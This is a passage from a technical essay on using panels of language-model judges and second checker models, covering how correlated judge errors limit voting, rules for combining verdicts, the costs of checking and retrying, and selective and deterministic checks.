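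### Panels that beat a single judge

The usual evidence for panels is an older study, *Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024), which compared GPT-4 with a panel of three smaller models: Command R, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5. The judges used a reference answer to decide whether a model had answered a question correctly. The table shows their agreement with human judges on three sets of questions, measured by Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement expected by chance.

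| | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.627 | 0.841 | 0.830 |
| Best member of the panel | 0.749 | 0.902 | 0.873 |
| Panel | 0.763 | 0.906 | 0.867 |

Verga and colleagues' panel beat GPT-4 every time, but their results mostly agree with Kohli's. GPT-4 was a poor judge on this task, and the panel scored only 0.014 and 0.004 higher than its own best member on two datasets and 0.006 lower on the third. Verga and colleagues suspected that GPT-4 was drawing on its own knowledge instead of matching the answer to the reference. Telling it not to "overthink" raised its score on Natural Questions from 0.627 to 0.725, about level with GPT-3.5. Kohli attributes the apparent disagreement to the older study comparing its panel with the average judge, but that study lists every judge separately and mainly compares the panel with GPT-4.

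The panel did rank chatbots better than any single judge. The average of its three scores had a correlation of 0.92 with a public ranking based on people's votes, and no single judge did better than 0.88. Averaging also reduced the effect of favouritism. On one set of questions, each model that served as a judge got its most inflated score from itself, and the other two judges didn't share that bias.

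A panel is also a reasonable choice for a developer who has no labelled answers and so can't tell which judge is best. Kohli's nine judges averaged 67.5% on MNLI, so the panel's 72.0% was well above the expected score of a judge picked at random. A developer with a labelled sample can pick the best judge instead, which removes most of the panel's advantage. In *SLMJury* (2026), which tested small models on judging whether answers were correct, the best three-judge panel scored 89.61% and the best single judge 89.55%. Judges that debated did no better than the strongest debater working alone. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* found that the median score of several judges was not clearly better than the best judge on any of seven sets of marked work.

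*SynthAVE* (Scarinci, Negri and colleagues, 2026) reports a clearer gain. At Amazon, seven models from different companies, each given three prompts, checked 12,726 machine-written labels against product descriptions, such as whether a laptop stand is silver. With an error correlation of 0.36, these 21 combinations of model and prompt were worth only 2.6 independent votes, but their majority was right on 95.2% of labels, compared with 92.1% for the best single combination.

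Part of that lead may come from the answer key. The researchers accepted the original label without review when the majority agreed with it, so a mistake shared by both counted as a right answer. Their audit suggests this happened on about 2% of the products. If the best judge was right on half of those, the panel's true lead was about one point instead of three.

Different models helped the Amazon panel more than different prompts did. Three models with one prompt each were right on 91.8% of labels, compared with 89.9% for one model with three prompts. Unanimity was also a better sign that a label was correct than in Kohli's test. An auditor checked 100 labels that all 21 judges had supported and found no mistakes, probably because a product description is usually enough to answer the question.

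### Rules for combining verdicts

A majority vote treats wrongly accepting an answer and wrongly rejecting one as equally bad. If false acceptance is much worse, a developer can require every judge to accept. If three independent judges each accept 30% of wrong answers, all three will accept only 2.7%. But suppose each judge still accepts 30% overall, every judge accepts the same 15% of wrong answers, and the judges are independent on the rest. Their errors on wrong answers then have a correlation of about 0.41. The table also assumes that each judge accepts 90% of right answers, that wrongful rejections are independent, and that the generator is right 80% of the time.

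| Judges who must all accept | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 90% | 81% | 73% | 59% |
| Wrong answers accepted, independent judges | 30% | 9% | 2.7% | 0.2% |
| Wrong answers accepted, some fool every judge | 30% | 18% | 15.5% | 15.0% |
| Precision, some fool every judge | 92.3% | 94.8% | 95.0% | 94.0% |

Nearly all the benefit comes from adding one judge. By the fifth, precision is falling, because each new judge rejects more right answers while the wrong answers that no judge catches still pass.

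Ullah and Serwadda (2026), in *Vibe Coding on Trial*, tested unanimity on database queries written by language models. They took the six best query-writers among 15 downloadable models and formed every possible committee from them. The committees judged 492 queries, and the researchers ran each query on ten test databases to check whether it was right. Some single judges accepted nearly all the right queries but also more than 60% of the wrong ones. The best pairs and trios accepted less than about 60% of the wrong queries and still accepted most of the right ones. Committees of four or five accepted few wrong queries but also rejected many more right ones. Results also depended on which models were on the committee, and the best committee for one model's queries was not always the best for another's.

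Kohli found that giving more accurate judges more weight raised the panel's score on MNLI by only 0.2 points. Dawid–Skene, the standard method when there is no answer key, estimates each judge's reliability from the votes alone. Like Weaver, it assumes that judges err independently, and it lowered accuracy on MNLI by 1.3 points.

Assuming that judges err independently can make a method choose the less likely verdict. Suppose that judges A and B always give the same verdict and are right 70% of the time, while C errs independently of them and is right 80% of the time. If A and B disagree with C, a method that assumes independence multiplies A's and B's odds to get (7/3)² ≈ 5.4, and chooses their verdict over C's, which has odds of 4. But B's verdict adds no information to A's, so their combined odds are only 7/3 ≈ 2.3, and C is more likely to be right.

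Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, correct for this with a model that physicists developed to describe magnets. Let $J_j$ be 1 if judge $j$ accepts the answer and 0 if it doesn't, and let $y$ stand for whether the answer is right. The probability of a pattern of votes is

$$P(J \mid y) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_j h_j^{(y)} J_j + \sum_{j<k} W_{jk}^{(y)} J_j J_k\Big)$$

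$h_j$ sets how readily judge $j$ accepts, and $W_{jk}$ is positive if judges $j$ and $k$ tend to accept together. If the $W$ terms are the same for right and wrong answers, the best rule is still a weighted vote, with weights that account for the correlations. If they differ, the best rule also depends on which pairs of judges agree.

Balasubramanian and colleagues proved that a method that assumes judges are independent can keep making errors at a fixed rate no matter how many judges are added, even when each judge is better than chance. In the same constructed cases, the best possible rule becomes almost perfect as judges are added, because the judges agree more strongly on one kind of answer than on the other. With six real judges, the researchers' own method, which accounts for correlation, beat the classical methods at assessing relevance, toxicity and summaries. Kohli tested a simpler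 correlation-based weighting, which raised accuracy by 1.4 points on RewardBench but lowered it by 2.5 points on AlphaNLI.

When judges give numerical scores, one faulty member can distort the average. If two judges give an answer 7 and 8 out of 10, and a third gives 1 because it refused to engage with the topic, the mean is 5.3 but the median is 7. In *RoPoLL*, Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky replace the mean with a more robust estimate and prove that it tolerates faults in up to half the panel. In their tests with deliberately corrupted scores, three judges with 38 billion parameters in total beat the best single judge, which had 675 billion.

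A developer with labelled examples can also *calibrate* the panel by learning how often each pattern of votes is right. Li (2026) argues in *Calibrate, Don't Curate* that weak judges are then worth keeping. In a choice between two options, a judge that is reliably wrong 70% of the time is as informative as one that is right 70% of the time, because the system can reverse its verdict. An ideal method can't do worse with more votes, since it can ignore any that don't help.

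The study's measurements are harder to accept. On one benchmark, calibrating all 38 judges gave a log loss of 0.016, compared with 0.019 for the five most accurate. Log loss is the average of $-\ln q$, where $q$ is the probability given to the right option. For a wrong choice between two options, $-\ln q$ is at least $\ln 2$, or 0.69, so an average of 0.016 means that at most 2.3% of the choices were wrong. Before calibration, 26% of the choices based on the same votes were wrong. Calibration normally changes a system's confidence and would rarely correct so many choices.

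### Errors that survive the vote

Combining verdicts works best on mistakes that only one judge makes, such as a refusal, a bias towards its own answers or a careless slip. Kohli's panel was wrong on 280 of the 1,000 MNLI items. On 51 of these, no judge had the right answer, so no way of weighting the votes could have produced it. A better rule could in principle have recovered the other 229, where at least one judge was right, but it would have had to identify when to trust the minority. The best rule Kohli tried gained only four items overall.

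If all the judges accept a false claim just as they accept true ones, no rule for combining their votes can tell the two apart, because the votes are the same in both cases. Calibration can show how likely a unanimous verdict is to be correct, which for Kohli's panel was 91% rather than 99.98%, but not which unanimous verdicts are wrong. *JuryProbe* (2026) therefore estimates when a whole panel is at risk of accepting a false claim, and sends those acceptances to a checker that consults outside evidence.

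## What a second strong model costs

Most of a panel's benefit comes from the first extra checker, so the choice is usually between one strong checker and none. That checker's cost has up to four parts: the text it reads, the text it writes, new attempts after a rejection, and the work of settling disagreements.

### Reading, reasoning and the verdict

Companies that sell access to models charge by the *token*, a fragment of text that averages about three-quarters of an English word. They usually charge several times as much for tokens a model writes as for tokens it reads. *Budget-Aware Test-Time Scaling via Discriminative Verification* (Montgomery, Tan and colleagues, 2025) explains that a model can process its whole input in one pass but has to produce its output one token at a time.

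The verdict is only a word or two, so the price of a check depends on how much the checker reads and how long it reasons. Suppose a million tokens cost $2 to read and $10 to write. The generator reads a 10,000-token request, reasons for 7,000 tokens and gives a 1,000-token answer, which costs 10 cents. The checker sees the request and the answer but not the reasoning.

| What the checker does | Tokens read | Tokens written | Cost |
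|---|---|---|---|
| Gives a verdict at once | 11,000 | Under 10 | 2.2 cents |
| Reasons briefly about the answer | 11,000 | 2,000 | 4.2 cents |
| Solves the problem again and compares | 11,000 | 8,000 | 10.2 cents |
| Does the same with 40,000 tokens of source files | 51,000 | 8,000 | 18.2 cents |

A model that checks its own work can sometimes avoid part of the charge for reading input, because the system can store the processed request and reuse it. A different model can't use that stored version, so it has to process the request from the beginning.

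Zhou and colleagues used GPT-4o to check answers from Qwen3-4B, a much smaller model, on 181 fairly easy mathematics problems. GPT-4o used an average of 193 tokens to check an answer, compared with 483 to solve a problem itself. The Qwen answers it accepted were right 95.4% of the time, compared with 95.2% for GPT-4o's own answers and 93.8% for Qwen's answers before checking.

The full saving is smaller than those two token counts suggest. Qwen also used 551 tokens per answer. Zhou and colleagues estimate that GPT-4o uses about 100 billion parameters for each token and Qwen about 4 billion, so including Qwen's work lowers the saving in computation from a factor of 2.5 to about 2.2. The counts also appear to leave out the tokens the models read. If a written token costs five times as much as a read one, the 551 tokens that GPT-4o had to read cost as much as 110 written ones, and the bill for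 GPT-4o falls by a factor of only 1.6.

The saving also depends on the generator being cheap. If GPT-4o had checked an equally expensive model that wrote 483 tokens per answer, the 193 tokens used for checking would have raised the cost by 40%.

Checking can also cost more than the work itself. The reviewers that Zhang and Shrestha tested wrote out complete solutions, which is one reason their reviews cost so much more than a single call. *Beyond Leaderboards* (Grynets, Koziuberda and colleagues, 2026) describes tests at the software company EPAM Systems in which language models moved databases from one system, Oracle, to another, PostgreSQL. Converting 1,802 files cost about $1.20, and having a model judge the results cost about $3. Part of the reason may be that the judge has to read both versions. In the same project, a judge changed its verdict on 16.2% of items when it saw them again,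 even with its randomness setting at zero. Running the judge twice to find the unstable verdicts would double the cost of judging.

### Twice the work, almost the same wait

Having two comparable models solve every task roughly doubles the computation but barely changes the wait, because the models run at the same time. The user waits for the slower model and then for a quick comparison.

Montgomery and colleagues timed a 32-billion-parameter model solving competition mathematics problems on a single Nvidia H100 chip. Generating one solution took an average of 273 seconds, two at once took 277 and four took 288. A chip writing one answer spends much of its time moving data in and out of memory, which leaves spare capacity for a few more. By eight solutions that capacity had run out, and the time rose to 448 seconds. A provider with many customers can fill the spare capacity with their requests,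 so it will charge for both solutions even though the second adds little delay.

A checker can't start until the generator has finished. In the same tests, a checker that reasoned at length took 552 seconds to check one solution twice. Solving and checking together took about 825 seconds, three times as long as solving alone. Each rejection adds another attempt and another check to the wait.

### The price of each error caught

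Suppose a generator gets 50 of 1,000 tasks wrong and a check costs 10 cents, so checking everything costs $100. A checker that catches 40% of the errors finds 20 of them, at $5 each. One that catches 90% finds 45, at about $2.22 each. If $c$ is the price of a check, $e$ the generator's error rate and $f$ the checker's false acceptance rate, then

$$\text{cost per error caught} = \frac{c}{e\,(1-f)}$$

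The effect of correlation is easiest to see when two equally accurate models answer true-or-false questions separately. Setting both error rates to $e$ in the false agreement formula gives the share of errors that the second model exposes (the coverage):

$$1-f = (1-e)(1-\rho)$$

| Error correlation | Errors exposed | Cost per error caught |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | $2.11 |
| 0.2 | 76% | $2.63 |
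| 0.4 | 57% | $3.51 |
| 0.75 | 24% | $8.42 |

Checking costs $100 in every row. When the two models' errors have a correlation of 0.75, each error caught costs four times as much as it would if the errors were independent. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6-Astra have roughly that correlation on financial passages. At 10 cents per passage, checking all 483 of those passages with the second model would have cost about $6 for each of the 8 errors it was certain to expose.

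The cost per caught error also rises as the generator improves. If the generator made 5 errors in 1,000 tasks instead of 50, a checker that still caught 90% of them would cost about $22 per caught error. It would probably catch less than 90%, because stronger generators make errors that are harder to detect.

### When the checker rejects a right answer

Someone has to deal with every rejection, and some rejected answers will be right. Suppose a person settles each rejection in a few minutes, at a cost of $5.

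| Cost per error caught | Checker catches 40% | Checker catches 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Checks only | $5.00 | $2.22 |
| Checks and reviews, no right answers rejected | $10.00 | $7.22 |
| Checks and reviews, 4% of right answers rejected | $19.50 | $11.44 |

Rejecting 4% of right answers sounds harmless, but with 950 right answers it produces 38 false alarms. The weaker checker therefore raises nearly two false alarms for each error it finds. In general, if $h$ is the cost of settling a rejection and $t$ is the share of right answers that the checker accepts,

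$$\text{cost per error caught} = \frac{c}{e(1-f)} + h\left(1+\frac{(1-e)(1-t)}{e(1-f)}\right)$$

When two equally accurate models answer the same true-or-false questions, there is one false alarm for every catch. Both models make the same number of errors, so if the first makes 28 that the second doesn't, the second must also make 28 that the first doesn't. Each catch therefore takes two reviews, or $10, however correlated the models' errors are. A third model at 10 cents a call would settle both disagreements for 20 cents, but it would sometimes choose the wrong answer.

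Losing a right answer is most expensive where right answers are rare, as in research mathematics. Nie and colleagues measure the burden by the number of solutions an expert has to review for each valid one that the checker keeps. If a share $a$ of the solutions are valid, that number is

$$1+\frac{(1-a)f}{a\,t}$$

which is one divided by the precision. Suppose 10% of solutions are valid. Without a checker, the expert reads ten for each valid one. Using the rejection rates that Nie and colleagues measured for gpt-oss-120b on competition problems, with a limit of 5% on wrongly rejected valid solutions, simple voting lowers that to 6.8. OSVerify lowers it to 3.8, or to 2.0 with extra training.

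Averaged over the benchmarks, OSVerify reduced expert reviews of invalid solutions by 46% compared with voting, and by 57% with the training. Collecting more votes did not close the gap, because the benefit of extra votes levelled off. The formula doesn't count the computation OSVerify uses to look for errors in every part of a solution. Leaving that out is reasonable if a review takes an expert several hours, but not if a person can settle the task in a minute.

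### Other uses for the same money

A developer could instead spend the checker's budget on more attempts by the generator and take a vote on the answer. Montgomery and colleagues compared this with two kinds of checker, one that reasons in writing before judging each solution and a small model (1.5 billion parameters) that reads each solution once and returns a score. The table gives the percentage of problems the 32-billion-parameter generator solved. AIME is a mathematics competition, and GPQA contains graduate-level science questions.

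| | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveBench Math | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One solution | 67.0 | 51.9 | 62.1 | 56.9 |
| Most common answer among 32 | 83.4 | 66.6 | 67.0 | 63.5 |
| Highest-scoring solution among 32 | 79.1 | 60.8 | 64.1 | 63.9 |
| Vote weighted by the scores | 85.6 | 68.8 | 67.5 | 65.0 |

On mathematics, picking the solution with the highest score from the scoring model was less accurate than a plain vote, because 32 solutions often include a wrong one with a very high score. A weighted vote, which adds up the scores for each answer, works better. If three solutions with the answer 12 score 0.3, 0.2 and 0.3, and two with the answer 15 score 0.9 and 0.8, a plain vote picks 12, but a weighted vote picks 15 by 1.7 to 0.8.

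Voting took a lot of computation for the accuracy it gained. On AIME 2025, it used 31 extra solutions per problem to gain 14.7 percentage points, or about 210 extra solutions for each additional right answer. Scoring the 32 solutions added 2% to the computation, about as much as generating two-thirds of a solution. It gained another 2.2 points, so each additional right answer took about as much computation as 30 solutions. The researchers first had to train the scoring model, for which they collected ten models' graded responses to 32,000 mathematics problems.

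The reasoning checker, Heimdall, needed over 50% more computation to judge the 32 solutions once than the generator had needed to write them. When each method had 13.8 minutes per problem, combining votes with the small model's scores beat Heimdall by up to 15.3 points. With 15.7 minutes the lead was 2.8 points, and beyond about 22.5 minutes Heimdall was ahead. When computation is limited, using it for checking means generating fewer solutions, which lowers the chance that the set contains a right answer for the checker to select. When more computation is available, further solutions add little and better selection becomes worth the extra computation.

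Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion about reasoning checkers in *When To Solve, When To Verify*. According to Montgomery and colleagues, Singhi and colleagues found that such a checker needed up to eight times as much computation as a plain vote to match it, and did only slightly better with 128 times as much. Singhi and colleagues also worked out that, as a budget grows, the number of solutions should grow 1.5 to 2 times as fast as the number of checks on each one. If that refers to the exponents of a power law, as it normally would, a developer who doubles the checks per solution should generate roughly three to four times as many solutions.

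These comparisons are weaker evidence against a second strong model than they appear. Heimdall's developers trained it from the same DeepSeek model that generated the solutions, so the test did not include an unrelated checker. Voting also requires short answers that a program can count, and it can't correct an error the generator repeats on every attempt. More samples are therefore a poor substitute for a different model when the output is a report or a plan, or when the generator's remaining mistakes are mostly the same each time.

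### Why retrying reaches a limit

When the checker rejects an answer, the system can have the generator try again instead of passing the answer to a person. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, explain that this is appealing because the system could in principle keep generating until an answer is right. Earlier research had found that the share of tasks with at least one right attempt rises predictably with the number of attempts, over a very wide range. But unit tests and model judges accept some wrong answers, and the loop stops at the first answer the checker accepts, even if it is wrong.

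The table shows the results for three kinds of question if the checker accepts 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, and if each attempt costs 20 cents, including its check.

| Generator's chance of being right | Average attempts until one passes | Final answers that are right | Cost per right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1.2 | 99% | $0.23 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 82% | $0.44 |
| 5% | 4.3 | 19% | $4.44 |

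The third column shows the precision for each kind of question. More attempts cannot raise it, because each new attempt has the same chance as the last of being wrong and still passing. The system costs the most to run on the hardest questions, where it still delivers about four wrong answers for every right one.

An answer that passes after several attempts deserves less trust than one that passes on the first. If the three kinds of question are equally common, answers that pass on the first attempt are right 82% of the time. Those that pass on the fifth are right only 33% of the time, because most of the questions left by then are hard. A developer should therefore limit the number of attempts, and either send the remaining questions to a person or say that the system has no answer.

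Real checkers may do worse than this, since the example assumes that the checker judges each attempt independently. If the generator keeps making a mistake that the checker can't detect, the first attempt that contains it will pass.

*NOVA* (Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard, 2026) finds a related limit for systems that search for new results, keep whatever the checker accepts, and train on it. A checker that is accurate enough at the start can become inadequate as the easy discoveries run out, because new valid results become rarer while invalid ones may stay just as common. Suppose 1% of attempts are new and valid, 60% are invalid, and the rest repeat known results. If the checker accepts 90% of valid results, the system will add more invalid results than new valid ones once the checker accepts over 1.5% of invalid results. If new valid results fall to 0.1% of attempts and invalid ones stay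 at 60%, that threshold falls to 0.15%.

### Checking only some answers

The average cost of catching an error can hide big differences between tasks. In the earlier example of 1,000 tasks with 50 errors, a cheap signal such as the generator's own confidence might pick out 300 doubtful answers that contain 40 of the errors. A 10-cent check that catches 90% of errors would then find 36 of them for $30, or 83 cents each. Checking the other 700 answers would cost $70 and find nine more, at $7.78 each. Those extra checks are worth paying for if an uncaught error costs the developer $500, but not if it costs $5.

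Checking only the answers a model doubts has a serious weakness, because models can be confident in the mistakes they share, as GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were. The choice of which answers to check should therefore also depend on the stakes, and checking a small random sample of the confident answers would show roughly how many errors are being missed.

Jenq and Shen (2026), in *BudgetVerify*, tested a system that chooses among three levels of checking for questions about company reports:

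- At the lowest level, the generator's answer stands.
- At the middle level, a checker starts from the generator's answer and corrects only obvious slips, such as a figure copied from the wrong year.
- At the highest level, the checker solves the problem without seeing the generator's answer, uses a calculator program for the arithmetic, confirms that its figures appear in the report, and only then compares the two answers.

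To decide which level to use, a small program called a router looks at features available before any check, such as whether the question mentions percentages, how many periods it covers, and how confident the generator was. Jenq and Shen trained it by running all three levels on 6,251 questions with known answers. For each question, the best level was the one with the highest value of

$$\text{correct} - \lambda \times \text{cost}$$

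where "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $\lambda$ sets how much accuracy a unit of cost is worth. If an error costs $5, a 10-cent check is worth running when it raises the chance of a right answer by more than two percentage points.

On 1,147 new questions, the router gave better accuracy for the money than using one level throughout, and this held for all six models tested. It often came close to the accuracy of the highest level while using fewer tokens. In some settings it matched or beat the highest level, which can happen because a strong checker sometimes changes a right answer. The first few checks brought most of the gain. With stronger generators, the router helped mainly by leaving right answers alone.

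The same model generated and checked each answer in this study, so the results do not show what checking with a different model would add. The savings also don't account for building the router, which needs thousands of questions with known answers and a run at every level for each model.

### Cheap checks before expensive ones

Another way to save is to let a cheap score decide which candidates deserve an expensive check. Dughmi, Haghifam and Kalayci (2026), in *Adaptive Generate-Rank-Verify*, worked out the best rule for a system that generates candidates until one passes. Let $c_g$ be the cost of generating and scoring a candidate, $c_v$ the cost of the expensive check, and $h$ the chance that a candidate with a given score will pass. The system should check a candidate only if $h$ exceeds a threshold $\tau$ that solves

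$$c_v \times \text{average of } \max(h-\tau,\,0) = \tau\,c_g$$

The average cost of finding a right answer is then $c_v/\tau$.

Suppose generating and scoring a candidate costs 1 cent and checking it costs 10. A fifth of candidates score high and have a 50% chance of passing, while the rest have a 5% chance. The threshold for checking is a one-third chance of passing, so the system should check only the high scorers, and a right answer costs 30 cents on average. Checking every candidate would raise that to 79 cents, because most of the money would go on checking candidates that are likely to fail.

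In practice, nobody knows these chances in advance, and they differ between problems. Dughmi and colleagues designed a method that starts with a few candidates, checks those with the highest scores, and keeps increasing both the number of candidates and the number of checks until a candidate passes. They compared it with the cheapest fixed plan that solved every problem for which the set of candidates contained a right answer. Their method solved the same problems while cutting the average cost by a factor of 2.9 on competition mathematics and 5.5 on programming. With the same average budget as the new method, the best fixed plan succeeded in 74.4% of mathematics trials and 88% of programming trials.

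The expensive checks in those experiments were comparison with the known answer and a set of hidden tests. The method takes their results as final, so it doesn't account for false acceptances. If the expensive check is a language model, the method will still save money, but false acceptances will again limit how much retries can help. The method also requires that answers with higher scores be more likely to pass. A score that favours well-written mistakes would send those to the expensive checker first.

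### Tests written in code

A deterministic test costs almost nothing to run, and where one exists, it should usually come before any model. InfoQ's *LLM Reliability Layers Under Test* reports a benchmark of six ways to make a system's output more reliable, in which deterministic checks beat paid models. Voting and self-correction only withheld doubtful records and did not repair wrong ones.

Withholding records can raise accuracy while reducing the number of correct records the system delivers. Suppose a system extracts 1,000 records and gets 900 right. A check that withholds 80 wrong records and 70 right ones raises accuracy from 90% to nearly 98%, but leaves 830 right records instead of 900. InfoQ therefore recommends tracking yield (the amount of usable output) as well as accuracy, and improving the first extraction before adding more checks.

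An exact test can still establish very little. Grynets and colleagues found that about 78% of PostgreSQL's "ok" verdicts proved nothing, because the database accepts a function's body without checking that the things it refers to exist. An empty migration scored better than the team's AI agent on every headline measure they had published until then. They now try each new measure on an agent that does nothing, and reject the measure if that agent wins. This check costs very little and would expose a careless model judge just as well.

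The team's stronger test compared the translated code's behaviour with that of a real Oracle database. Of 216 units of code, 108 were demonstrably correct. A full run costs $3 to $4, or 3 to 4 cents per demonstrably correct unit. Building the test was harder than running it. One network outage was recorded as 109 failed translations, and a fault in how the test undid failed installations accounted for about 32 of the 41 units marked as blocked. Engineers had to find and repair these faults before the results were reliable. That effort is worthwhile when the same test will run many times, but may not be for a single small job.

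### What falling prices change

Cheaper tokens make a check less expensive to run, but a person still has to review what it flags. In the earlier example with $5 reviews, the better checker cost $11.44 per error caught. Cutting the price of a check from 10 cents to 1 cent lowers that to $9.44, a saving of 17%, because nearly all of the remaining cost is the reviewer's time. At lower token prices, reducing false alarms therefore saves more than finding a cheaper checker.

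Lower prices also make it reasonable to check answers that were not worth checking before. In the example of selective checking, the nine errors among the 700 confident answers would cost 78 cents each to find instead of $7.78. But if all prices fall by the same proportion, a second model still doubles the computing bill, and the money spent on a checker could still pay for the same number of extra attempts instead.

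The correlation between two models' errors does not depend on the models' prices, and neither does the limit on retries. If the generator improves while prices fall, the cost per error caught may not fall, because there are fewer errors to catch. If each check costs 1 cent and the generator makes 5 errors in 1,000 tasks, a checker that catches 90% of them costs $2.22 per error caught.
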